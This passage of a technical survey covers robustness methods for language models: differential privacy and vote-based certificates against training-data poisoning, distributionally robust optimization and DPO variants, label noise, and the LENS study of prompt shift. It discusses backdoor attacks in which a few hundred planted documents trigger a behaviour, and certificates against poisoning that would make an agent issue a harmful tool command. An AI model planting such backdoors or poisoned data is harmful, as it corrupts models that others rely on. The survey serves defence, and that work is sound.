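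Language models don't satisfy these conditions, because their loss is almost flat in many directions and $\lambda$ is close to zero or negative. The backdoor experiments are also evidence against a coefficient proportional to $1/n$, which would shrink as the corpus grew. If 250 added documents raise the loss on a triggered prompt from about 0 to about 1, at least one of them must raise it by 0.004 or more, and this holds at every corpus size in the study.

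#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy forces a training procedure to limit each record's influence. Let $M(D)$ be the model that a randomised procedure $M$ produces from a data set $D$. The procedure is $(\kappa,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\kappa}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible models and every two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. The usual method limits how much any record can contribute to a training step and then adds random noise. Its purpose is to stop a model from revealing personal data, but the same inequality limits what a planted record can do. If $S$ contains all models with a certain backdoor, one record can raise the chance of getting such a model by at most a factor of $e^\kappa$, plus $\delta$.

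The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of corrupted records grows. With $\kappa=2$ and $\delta=0$, one record can multiply the chance by up to 7.4, but the factor for 250 records is $e^{500}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. Keeping the factor at 7.4 for 250 records would require $\kappa=0.008$ and far more noise. In practice, noisy training may still prevent an attack that the guarantee does not rule out.

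*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, on the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models. Google describes it as the largest open model of this kind to date and acknowledges that it is still less capable than models trained without privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) illustrates the gap by scoring the factual accuracy of generated text. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On AI topics, the scores were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%, respectively. Gemma 3 is a newer design than Gemma 2, so privacy may not account for the whole difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3.

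#### Voting among separately trained models

Partition-based certificates give a guarantee without adding noise. A developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A changed record affects only one part, so it can alter only one vote. This reduces the leading answer's margin by at most 2, so if the margin is at least $2k+1$ votes, no $k$ changes to the data can alter the result.

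Text is harder to certify than a single answer, because changing one word also changes the context for all later words. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the method to sequences. They also certify that an adversary can't produce one *particular* harmful output, which is a weaker guarantee but often a more useful one. Suppose 100 models cast 60 votes for word A, 30 for B and 10 for a harmful word C. An adversary can put B ahead by moving 16 votes from A to B, but would need to move 26 from A to C for C to win.

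In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified that an adversary who changed up to 0.5% of the data could not make an AI agent issue a chosen harmful command to a software tool. Voting also reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. They focus on training after pretraining. If all the voting models start from the same pretrained model, a document planted in its corpus can affect every vote, and the certificate doesn't cover that attack.

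Generating text this way is slow because every model has to run, and Ghitu and Wicker say this problem remains unsolved. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes it faster but weakens the guarantee. Applying the method to pretraining would be much more demanding. A certificate against 250 planted documents requires a margin of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens for their largest model. Splitting those tokens among 501 models would give each about 520 million, enough for a model of 26 million parameters at their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is about a fifth the size of the GPT-2 models in the noise experiment.

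## Does training against the worst nearby distribution make a language model more robust?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimise its worst-case risk instead of its average risk. In experiments it has made language models better at rare topics and at preferences that the training data under-represent, though average accuracy often fell somewhat. It works by giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss, which often include wrong labels and garbled text. DRO is therefore most useful when the data are clean or when a developer can name the groups to protect. When neither is true, it can do worse than ordinary training.

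### A game between a model and an adversary

DRO chooses a model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ R_Q(f_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal Q$ is a set of distributions near the training distribution. This is a game for two players. The adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal Q$ on which the current model has the highest risk, the model adjusts its parameters to lower that risk, and the two alternate. In a KL ball the adversary can only reweight the training examples, and in a transport ball it can also alter them.

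In group DRO, someone divides the data into groups beforehand and the adversary chooses only their proportions $q_g$. If $R_g$ is the risk on group $g$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(f_\theta)=\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(f_\theta),$$

because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the worst group.

The customer-service chatbot failed on 2% of questions about bills and 30% of questions about refunds. Suppose a different training method changes these rates to 6% and 12%. With refunds at 10% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises from 4.8% to 6.6%. Ordinary training minimizes average error, which favors the first version, while group DRO minimizes the worst group's error, which favors the second. The second version makes fewer errors overall once refunds exceed about 18% of the traffic. If a recall raises refunds to half of the traffic, the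 second version fails on 9% of questions and the first on 16%.

### Topics instead of arbitrary sentences

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained language models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and measured a perplexity of 32 on other reviews. When they kept those sentences and added enough news text to reduce the reviews' share of the training data to 10%, the perplexity rose to 43. If every run lasted the stated 30,000 batches, the model trained on the mixture was trained on each review about a tenth as often, which probably explains part of the rise.

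They first used CVaR to train against the worst 20% of sentences of any kind. Perplexity exceeded 80 at every mixture of reviews and news. The worst fifth of a corpus can consist entirely of ungrammatical or garbled sentences, and a model trained to do well on those gets worse at everything else.

The researchers then sorted the sentences into ten topics by the words they contained and let the adversary change only the topics' proportions. With $\alpha=0.2$, no topic's share could grow more than fivefold. If three topics had shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, in decreasing order of loss, the adversary would raise the first to its limit of 50%, give the other 50% to the second and leave nothing for the third.

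Topics alone were not enough, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. News has a higher loss than reviews even for the best possible model, so the adversary would keep choosing news. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, which they got from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. For a topic $z$ with distribution $P_z$, the remaining loss approximates

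$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_z}\big[\log P_z(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(P_z\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the language model. The adversary now favours topics on which the model has the most room to improve.

With reviews at 10% of the training text, this method lowered perplexity by 5.5 points, recovering half of the 11 points lost. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which weren't in the training data. A version given the source corpus of each sentence did only slightly better than the one using automatic topics. On a corpus of reviews alone, where there was nothing to protect against, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points.

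These models had to assign a probability to each sentence without context showing what kind of text it came from. A current chatbot can usually use its prompt to distinguish a restaurant review from a news report, so it has less need to trade one topic off against another, and the same method would probably help it less.

DoReMi, a 2023 method, applies group DRO to the sources of a pretraining corpus, such as web pages, books and code. A small model trains normally and provides the baseline loss for each source. A second small model then trains with group DRO. The average weight that the adversary gives each source becomes that source's proportion of the training data for a much larger model, which trains normally.

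Very different mixtures can perform about equally well, so a gain over one default mixture doesn't show that the new proportions are the best. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of a simple classifier for 117,649 mixtures of four groups. Equal shares gave an accuracy of 0.921 on a balanced test, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 0.918. In experiments on images and text, they also found unbalanced mixtures that did about as well as balanced ones.

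DRO can also be used in fine-tuning. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) used it to reduce social stereotypes in BERT models, which are small language models that fill in missing words. They report much less bias with little loss of performance. However, the formulas they print for two of their comparison methods look wrong. Their formula for topic CVaR keeps the worst sentences *within* every topic, while Oren and colleagues kept whole topics, so garbled sentences regain their influence. Their formula for group DRO weights each group's loss by its frequency in the batch, which gives the ordinary average. If the code matches the formulas, beating these versions is weak evidence that their method would beat the original ones.

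### Training on preferences

Developers often finish training a chatbot on preference data, in which each item is a prompt $s$, a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs with the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-|s)}\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac1{1+e^{-t}}.$$

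Here $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may differ. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

People who use a chatbot may have different preferences from those who labelled its preference data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore minimise the highest average DPO loss over a ball of distributions around that data. Their WDPO method defines the ball by Wasserstein distance, and their KLDPO method defines it by KL divergence. Solving either problem exactly is impractical for a language model, so each method uses an approximation.

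#### Two approximations

WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+\rho\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The penalty comes from approximating the loss as linear near each example. Moving example $i$ by a small vector $\delta_i$ changes its loss by about $\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\cdot\delta_i$, where $z_i$ has to be an embedding if the example is text. If the root mean square length of the moves is at most $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average rise in this linear approximation to the penalty.

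The theorem that justifies the penalty applies when $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which is the scale of sampling error. For 10,000 pairs, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants. A difference between the labellers and the users doesn't shrink as a developer collects more pairs from the same labellers, so the theorem doesn't cover the shift that motivated the method.

KLDPO leaves the pairs unchanged and gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the pair's loss. This is the same weighting as in the most sensitive distribution for KL stability. A smaller $\tau$ means a stronger adversary. Xu and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 0.1. At $\tau=0.005$, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times the weight. Applied literally, the formula would make almost every update depend on the single hardest pair in the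 batch.

#### How much data the methods need

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters found by WDPO and KLDPO shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. At these rates, halving the error would take 16 times as much data for WDPO and KLDPO and 4 times as much for DPO. They left open whether a better analysis could prove the same rate for all three.

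Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, prove that the squared error in the estimated parameters shrinks like $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, for WDPO, KLDPO and their own method, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This matches the rate for ordinary preference training, so the slower rate in the earlier analysis came from its proof and not from DRO itself. Both analyses assume a simplified model that computes scores from fixed features, whereas language models learn their features. The rates also measure distance to the best parameters for the chosen ball of distributions, which may not be good parameters for the actual users.

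Their own method, DRO-REBEL, replaces the DPO loss with a regression. At each step $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes two answers, $a^1$ and $a^2$, and a reward model $r$ scores them. The loss is

$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1|s)}{\pi_t(a^1|s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^2|s)}{\pi_t(a^2|s)}\Big]-\big[r(s,a^1)-r(s,a^2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The difference in log-probabilities thus learns to match the difference in reward. DRO-REBEL minimises the worst case of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. The first two lead to a gradient penalty and to exponential weights again, and the third requires a search over one extra number. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods on two of Xu and colleagues' tasks and on a separate data set about helpfulness and harmlessness.

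#### What the experiments compared

Xu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training and got much worse as the two diverged, while the robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, stayed stable. In a second experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five objectives in the evaluation, including three that were not used in training.

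They also trained larger models and tested them on six standard benchmarks. The table shows the results for four of these and the average of all six. Where they tried several settings, it shows the one with the highest average.

| Model | Training | Following instructions (IFEval) | Maths (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
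| Llama 3.2 1B | WDPO | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | KLDPO | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KLDPO | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

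KLDPO's gains were large on instructions and maths for the two bigger models, but the 8B model lost 8 points on multistep reasoning. WDPO barely differed from DPO overall.

After DPO, the 8B model solved 3% of the maths problems, fewer than the 1B model. This suggests that DPO damaged the larger model, and KLDPO may simply have done less damage. Scores from before preference training would settle this, but the paper's table doesn't include them. These benchmarks also have right answers, so they only indirectly test whether a model copes with users who have different tastes.

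The labels were also unusually clean, because a reward model scored ten answers to each prompt and only the best and worst were paired. Human labellers often compare answers of similar quality and disagree about them.

### One wrong label can take half the weight

Suppose a model trains on ten yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, so it gives the same probability $p$ of "yes" to each. The right answer is always "yes", but one of the ten questions is mislabelled "no". Ordinary training minimises the average cross-entropy loss, which gives $p=0.9$. With correct labels it would give $p=1$, so the wrong label lowers $p$ by 0.1, which is its share of the data.

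Now train against the worst fifth, which is two questions. As long as $p$ is above 0.5, the mislabelled question has the highest loss, and the worst two are that one and any other. Their average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log(1-p)-\log p\big],$$

which is lowest at $p=0.5$. Below 0.5, the worst two are both correctly labelled and the loss is higher. DRO has raised the weight of the wrong label from 10% to 50%, and the model has learned nothing.

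If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupted, corrupted items can make up as much as $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the worst group of size $\alpha$. With 1% of labels wrong and $\alpha=0.05$, up to 20% of that group can be mislabeled. A smaller $\alpha$ protects smaller groups but also makes the model more vulnerable to errors in the data.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two kinds of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly less accurate,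 but both kinds of DRO got much worse again.

However, the arithmetic would be the same if the tenth label were correct. Suppose the items are preference pairs, and nine people like short answers while one likes long ones. Moving $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 is then what DRO is supposed to do, because it stops the model from ignoring the minority. We can't tell from the losses alone whether the tenth item is a mistake or a minority taste, so every remedy needs other information.

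For preference data, group robust preference optimization (2024) gets that information from a separate set of pairs for each group of users. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method trains on a weighted sum of the groups' DPO losses and optimises against the worst weights. A few wrong labels matter less because they gain weight only when their whole group does. Dr. DPO instead addresses noisy preference pairs, according to Sahu and Wells, using a DRO formulation with a parameter for how reliable the pairs are. Another method that Xu and colleagues mention corrects for flipped labels but needs to know what share of the labels is flipped. A developer who wants to limit the effect of wrong labels and also protect neglected users can't assume that a method designed for one will do the other.

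### Discarding the examples with the highest loss

DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, lets the developer set aside a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data as probable outliers. It minimises

$$\min_{P'}\Big\{\overline R(P'):\ P_{\mathrm{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P'\text{ for some }\tilde P'\Big\},$$

where $\overline R(P')$ is the worst-case risk around $P'$. In practice, it sorts each batch by loss, drops the top $\varepsilon$ and applies DRO to the rest. In the example of the ten questions, a model with $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ drops the wrong label, and $p$ then rises towards 1.

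Zhai and colleagues prove that corruption does little harm if extreme losses are rare enough. If the average of $\ell^{2k}$ is bounded, the model's CVaR on clean data is within about $\varepsilon^{1-1/(2k)}$ of the best possible value, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. With 1% corruption, this gap is about 0.1 for $k=1$ and 0.03 for $k=2$, ignoring constants. The proof covers the ideal minimum, which the batch procedure may not find. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the procedure has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data.

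DORO can also discard examples from a genuine minority. In Zhai and colleagues' tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, a setting they used, DORO could in principle drop that whole group. It still improved accuracy for the worst group on CelebA, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale. But that accuracy fell when they set $\varepsilon$ too high.

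### Reweighting towards a clean set

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, judge training examples by optimal transport instead of by loss. Their method, POTER, requires a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. It combines these groups into a reference distribution, giving more weight to groups that are rare in training, and then computes the optimal transport between the training data and this reference. The transport cost between examples with different labels is infinite, so they are never matched.

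The dual of the transport problem gives each training example $i$ a number $f_i$, which measures how much the transport distance would grow if that example gained weight. POTER trains once, in the ordinary way, with weights

$$w_i\propto e^{-f_i/\tau}.$$

KLDPO uses the same exponential form as POTER, but with the loss in place of $-f_i$. It therefore gives more weight to examples with high loss, while POTER gives more weight to examples that resemble the reference.

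Most of the tests used images. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead. The rare groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", POTER compares it with real waterbirds on land and gives it a low weight because its embedding is far from theirs. The table shows the accuracy for the worst group before and after the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels. KNN-RAD is an earlier method that corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours.

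| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% flipped | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

Group DRO lost more than 34 points on both data sets, even though it used the group of every training example. Knowing the groups doesn't help much when the labels within them are wrong. When Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in only the rare groups of Waterbirds, POTER still reached 78.3%, while KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%.

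The method may not transfer easily to chatbots. It works because a mislabelled bird looks different from other birds with the same label. If a training answer says that a poisonous mushroom is edible, its embedding may be very close to that of a correct answer about another mushroom. Free-text answers also don't fall into a few classes, so the method can't compare each answer with others in its class. Jo and colleagues tested it on one text data set, without adding noise, and say that groups missing from the validation set remain an open problem.

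### When ordinary training does as well

That text data set is CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which a model must detect toxic language. Zhai and colleagues also used it, with BERT. The results show that the gains for text can be modest.

| Source | Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Ordinary | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Zhai and colleagues | CVaR | 89.1% | 63.9% |
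| Zhai and colleagues | CVaR with DORO | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | Ordinary | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| Jo and colleagues | Group DRO | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Jo and colleagues | POTER | 89.9% | 71.0% |

CVaR without outlier removal lowered average accuracy by 3 points and didn't help the worst group. DORO improved on ordinary training by 3.4 points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The two papers' results for ordinary training differ by 6 points, so choices such as how to define the groups and when to stop training may matter about as much as the robust method. Of the DRO methods, Group DRO helped most clearly, by about 10 points, and it used a group label for every training comment.

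One reason for small gains is that a large model can often fit all of its training data. If its loss is close to zero on every example, it is also close to zero under every reweighting, so the adversary can barely raise it. Ordinary training and DRO then have nearly the same solutions, although the model may still fail on *new* examples from a rare group. This applies most to fine-tuning, where a model trains on a small data set several times. In pretraining, some loss is unavoidable and the model's limited capacity is shared between topics, so the adversary's choice of weights still affects what the model learns.

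Simple alternatives also perform well. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that balancing the groups by resampling or reweighting matches the best methods on most benchmarks. It also cites work suggesting that ordinary training already learns the features needed for rare groups, and that retraining only the last layer on balanced data is enough to use them. Jo and colleagues' comparison only partly supports this. Retraining the last layer on group-labelled training data raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.2% on Waterbirds, but on CivilComments it reached 58.0%, slightly below ordinary training.

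Zhai (2025), who also led the DORO paper, concludes in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* that reweighting samples usually doesn't work as expected under distribution shift. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and BERT-sized models, and direct comparisons on large chatbots are still rare.

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to decide when to stop training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied from one pass through the data to the next with a standard deviation of about 21 points under CVaR and 17 under DORO, compared with 9 under ordinary training, so the result depends heavily on the stopping point. Zhai and colleagues chose that point by checking accuracy on the worst group in a validation set with group labels. They tried several ways of choosing it without labels, but none was satisfactory.

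## Does measured distance predict how much a language model loses in use?

Measured distance only weakly predicts how much performance a language model loses in use. In the main study of real prompts, models tended to lose more as users' prompts moved away from the training data over time. But across different kinds of change, larger distances did not consistently go with larger losses. Distance between prompts also misses changes in the right answers, which can happen even when the prompts stay the same. Transport is more useful after a shift has happened, when an evaluator has a sample of the new data and wants to know which old test results still apply to it.

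### A contest between models trained on different prompts

Seegmiller and Preum built their study, LENS, from WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. They kept the first prompt of each English conversation and the model's reply, which left 479,000 pairs. They then split the pairs in three ways:

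- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months, and tested models on prompts from later months than those in the training data (64 settings).
- **User group.** They treated each IP address as one user and grouped users by how early they first appeared and how often they wrote. This gave eight usable groups, and every ordered pair of groups was a setting (56).
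- **Place.** They used nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo, again in ordered pairs (72).

This makes 192 settings with 27 different training sets. The researchers fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, producing 81 fine-tuned models. Each training set had 10,000 prompts, except those for places, which had 5,000.

The test in each setting compared the fine-tuned model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same group or place as the test prompts. In the time settings, the oracle was trained on all months up to and including the test month, so some of its training data came from the same months as the other model's. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer.

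### Four ways to measure the distance

The main measure was MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed to compare machine-written text with human text. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the shares of the two samples that fall into each cluster of embeddings. To keep KL divergence finite, MAUVE measures the divergence of each from mixtures of the two. This produces the curve

$$\Big\{\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big):\ R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\ 0<\lambda<1\Big\},$$

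and the score is the area under it. A score of 1 means that the proportions are identical, and lower scores mean a greater distance.

The score depends heavily on the constant $c$, which sets its scale. Suppose the customer-service chatbot's questions form two clusters, bills and refunds, and the recall raises refunds from 10% to 50% of questions. The score is 0.97 with $c=1$ and 0.67 with $c=5$. If the two samples share no cluster, the score is 0.5 with $c=1$ and 0.004 with $c=5$. Pillutla and colleagues report that MAUVE can be highly robust to the choice of embedding, clustering and scaling. They presumably mean its ranking of text generators, because the scores themselves change greatly with $c$. They used 5,000 generated texts per task, while LENS used samples of 1,000 prompts.

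The Δ-score, which Seegmiller and Preum introduced in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (2023), uses a measure of how central a text is to a collection. The score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as central to the old prompts as a random old prompt is. It is 0.5 if nothing has changed, but it can also be 0.5 after a large change, for example if half of the new prompts are more central than any old one and the other half are less central than any old one.

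The other two measures were BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases, and the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the new prompts. Perplexity hardly distinguished the splits from random samples, perhaps because pretraining had covered so much varied text. The printed perplexities are around 0.01, but perplexity can't be below 1, so they must be on some transformed scale.

The table shows averages over the three models. Higher values of MAUVE, Δ-score and BLEU mean that the prompts are more similar.

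| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Loss rate | Win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

(The paper gives the loss rate for user groups as 88% in some places.)

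### Does more distance mean more loss?

Measured distance did not predict the loss rate across the three splits. Prompts from different user groups were closer together than prompts from different months on all three measures in the table, but the loss rate was twice as high for the user-group split. Prompts from different places were much further apart than prompts from different user groups, and the loss rate was about the same.

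Seegmiller and Preum report that distance and loss are correlated within each split, but they show this only in charts, without coefficients. Both rose as the time between the training and test data grew. Between places, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on prompts from California, below the average of 88%, and the two sets of prompts were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54. But 0.54 is also the average for the time settings, where models lost only 44% of comparisons, so an operator could not predict the loss from the MAUVE score alone.

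The correlations are also limited by how little the loss rates vary beyond chance. With 100 prompts per setting, chance alone would give a loss rate near 44% a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is about what each of the three models showed across the time settings. Averaging over settings with the same gap removes some of this noise, so the upward trend may well be real, but the distance can't explain much of the difference between individual settings.

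The choice of embedding also changes the distance without changing the loss. LENS embeds prompts with the tested model. For the time settings, the Δ-score was 0.496 with Llama, almost the same as for random samples, but 0.418 and 0.405 with the two Qwen models. All three models had loss rates of 44% or 45%.

#### What the loss rate measures

Let $f_P$ be the model trained on the old prompts and $f_Q$ the oracle. An operator wants to know how much worse the model has become, which is $R_Q(f_P)-R_P(f_P)$. The contest compares $f_P$ with $f_Q$ on the new prompts, so it is closer to a test of whether newer training data would help. If the oracle's answers were always slightly better, the loss rate would be 100% even if no user noticed the difference. The loss rate could also show a draw while both models became less useful, if the new prompts were much harder for both.

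A loss rate also needs a baseline. On the time split, two equally good models would each lose about 41% of comparisons, given the number of ties. The older model lost 44%, so it was only slightly worse than the oracle. The paper's headline figure, an "average loss" of 73%, is the mean of the three loss rates, not a 73% drop in quality.

The results for user groups and places are harder to explain away, but they are suspiciously one-sided. Better training data for one group can't be the reason, because each pair of groups appears in both directions. A judge that favoured the first answer could distort the results, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the order. But the judge presumably worked the same way on the time split, where the results were nearly even.

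One possible explanation is that the oracle had already trained on prompts from the same people. High-volume users often sent variations of one template. Both sample prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, which suggests that a few heavy users supplied much of the data for each place. On the time split, many users probably wrote in both the earlier and the later months, so both models could learn their habits. Keeping some users in each group out of the oracle's training data would test this explanation. Comparing models trained on random samples would show how large the loss rate is when there is no shift.

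The base models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the study used only these small sets of prompts to teach them to follow instructions. Developers of large commercial chatbots use much broader data, so their models may lose less when a new group of users arrives. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, but this range is too narrow to predict the behaviour of much larger models. A limited search found no comparable test of the frontier models of 2026.

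### The same prompts with new answers, and new prompts with the same errors

LENS assumes that the right answer to each prompt stays the same. If those answers change, every distance between prompts can be zero while the model performs much worse.

The customer-service chatbot again starts with error rates of 2% on bills, 30% on refunds and 4.8% overall. The company then shortens its refund deadline from 30 days to 14. Suppose half of the refund questions are about the deadline, and the chatbot used to answer 70% of these correctly with "30 days". Those answers are now wrong, so the error rate on refunds rises from 30% to 65%, and the overall rate from 4.8% to 8.3%. Users send the same questions as before, so MAUVE stays at 1.

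Now suppose the deadline stays the same but the company's app starts adding an account number and a standard greeting to every message. If this header changes the embeddings so much that no new message falls into an old cluster, MAUVE drops to 0.004 with $c=5$. But the header doesn't affect the chatbot's answers, so its error rate stays at 4.8%.

*Explanation Shift* (2023) argues that monitoring both the inputs and the model's predictions is not enough, and cites theorems on the impossibility of predicting how much a model will degrade. In the refund deadline example, the questions and the chatbot's answers are the same in the weeks before and after the change, but the error rate rises from 4.8% to 8.3%. No formula that uses only questions and answers can be right in both weeks. A correct estimate also requires either fresh labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

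### How often do the right answers change?

Concept shift is common in tables of people or events. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another. They examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and concept shift was the main cause in 80% of them. (The paper also reports that concept shift caused over half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs.) The table shows some of their examples, and its last column shows how well accuracy on the old data predicted accuracy on the new data across many models, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

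| Task and change | Fall in accuracy | Share due to concept shift | $R^2$ of old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (simulated) | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

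When only the inputs shifted, the models that did best on the old data tended to do best on the new data, though all of them might lose accuracy. Accuracy on the old data was a poor predictor of which model would do best when the right answers changed. The revised version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, also reports that robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones on these data.

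To divide a loss between the two causes, the researchers use a shared distribution, proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, that gives the most weight to inputs common in both data sets. Comparing the old and new answers on this distribution isolates the concept shift.

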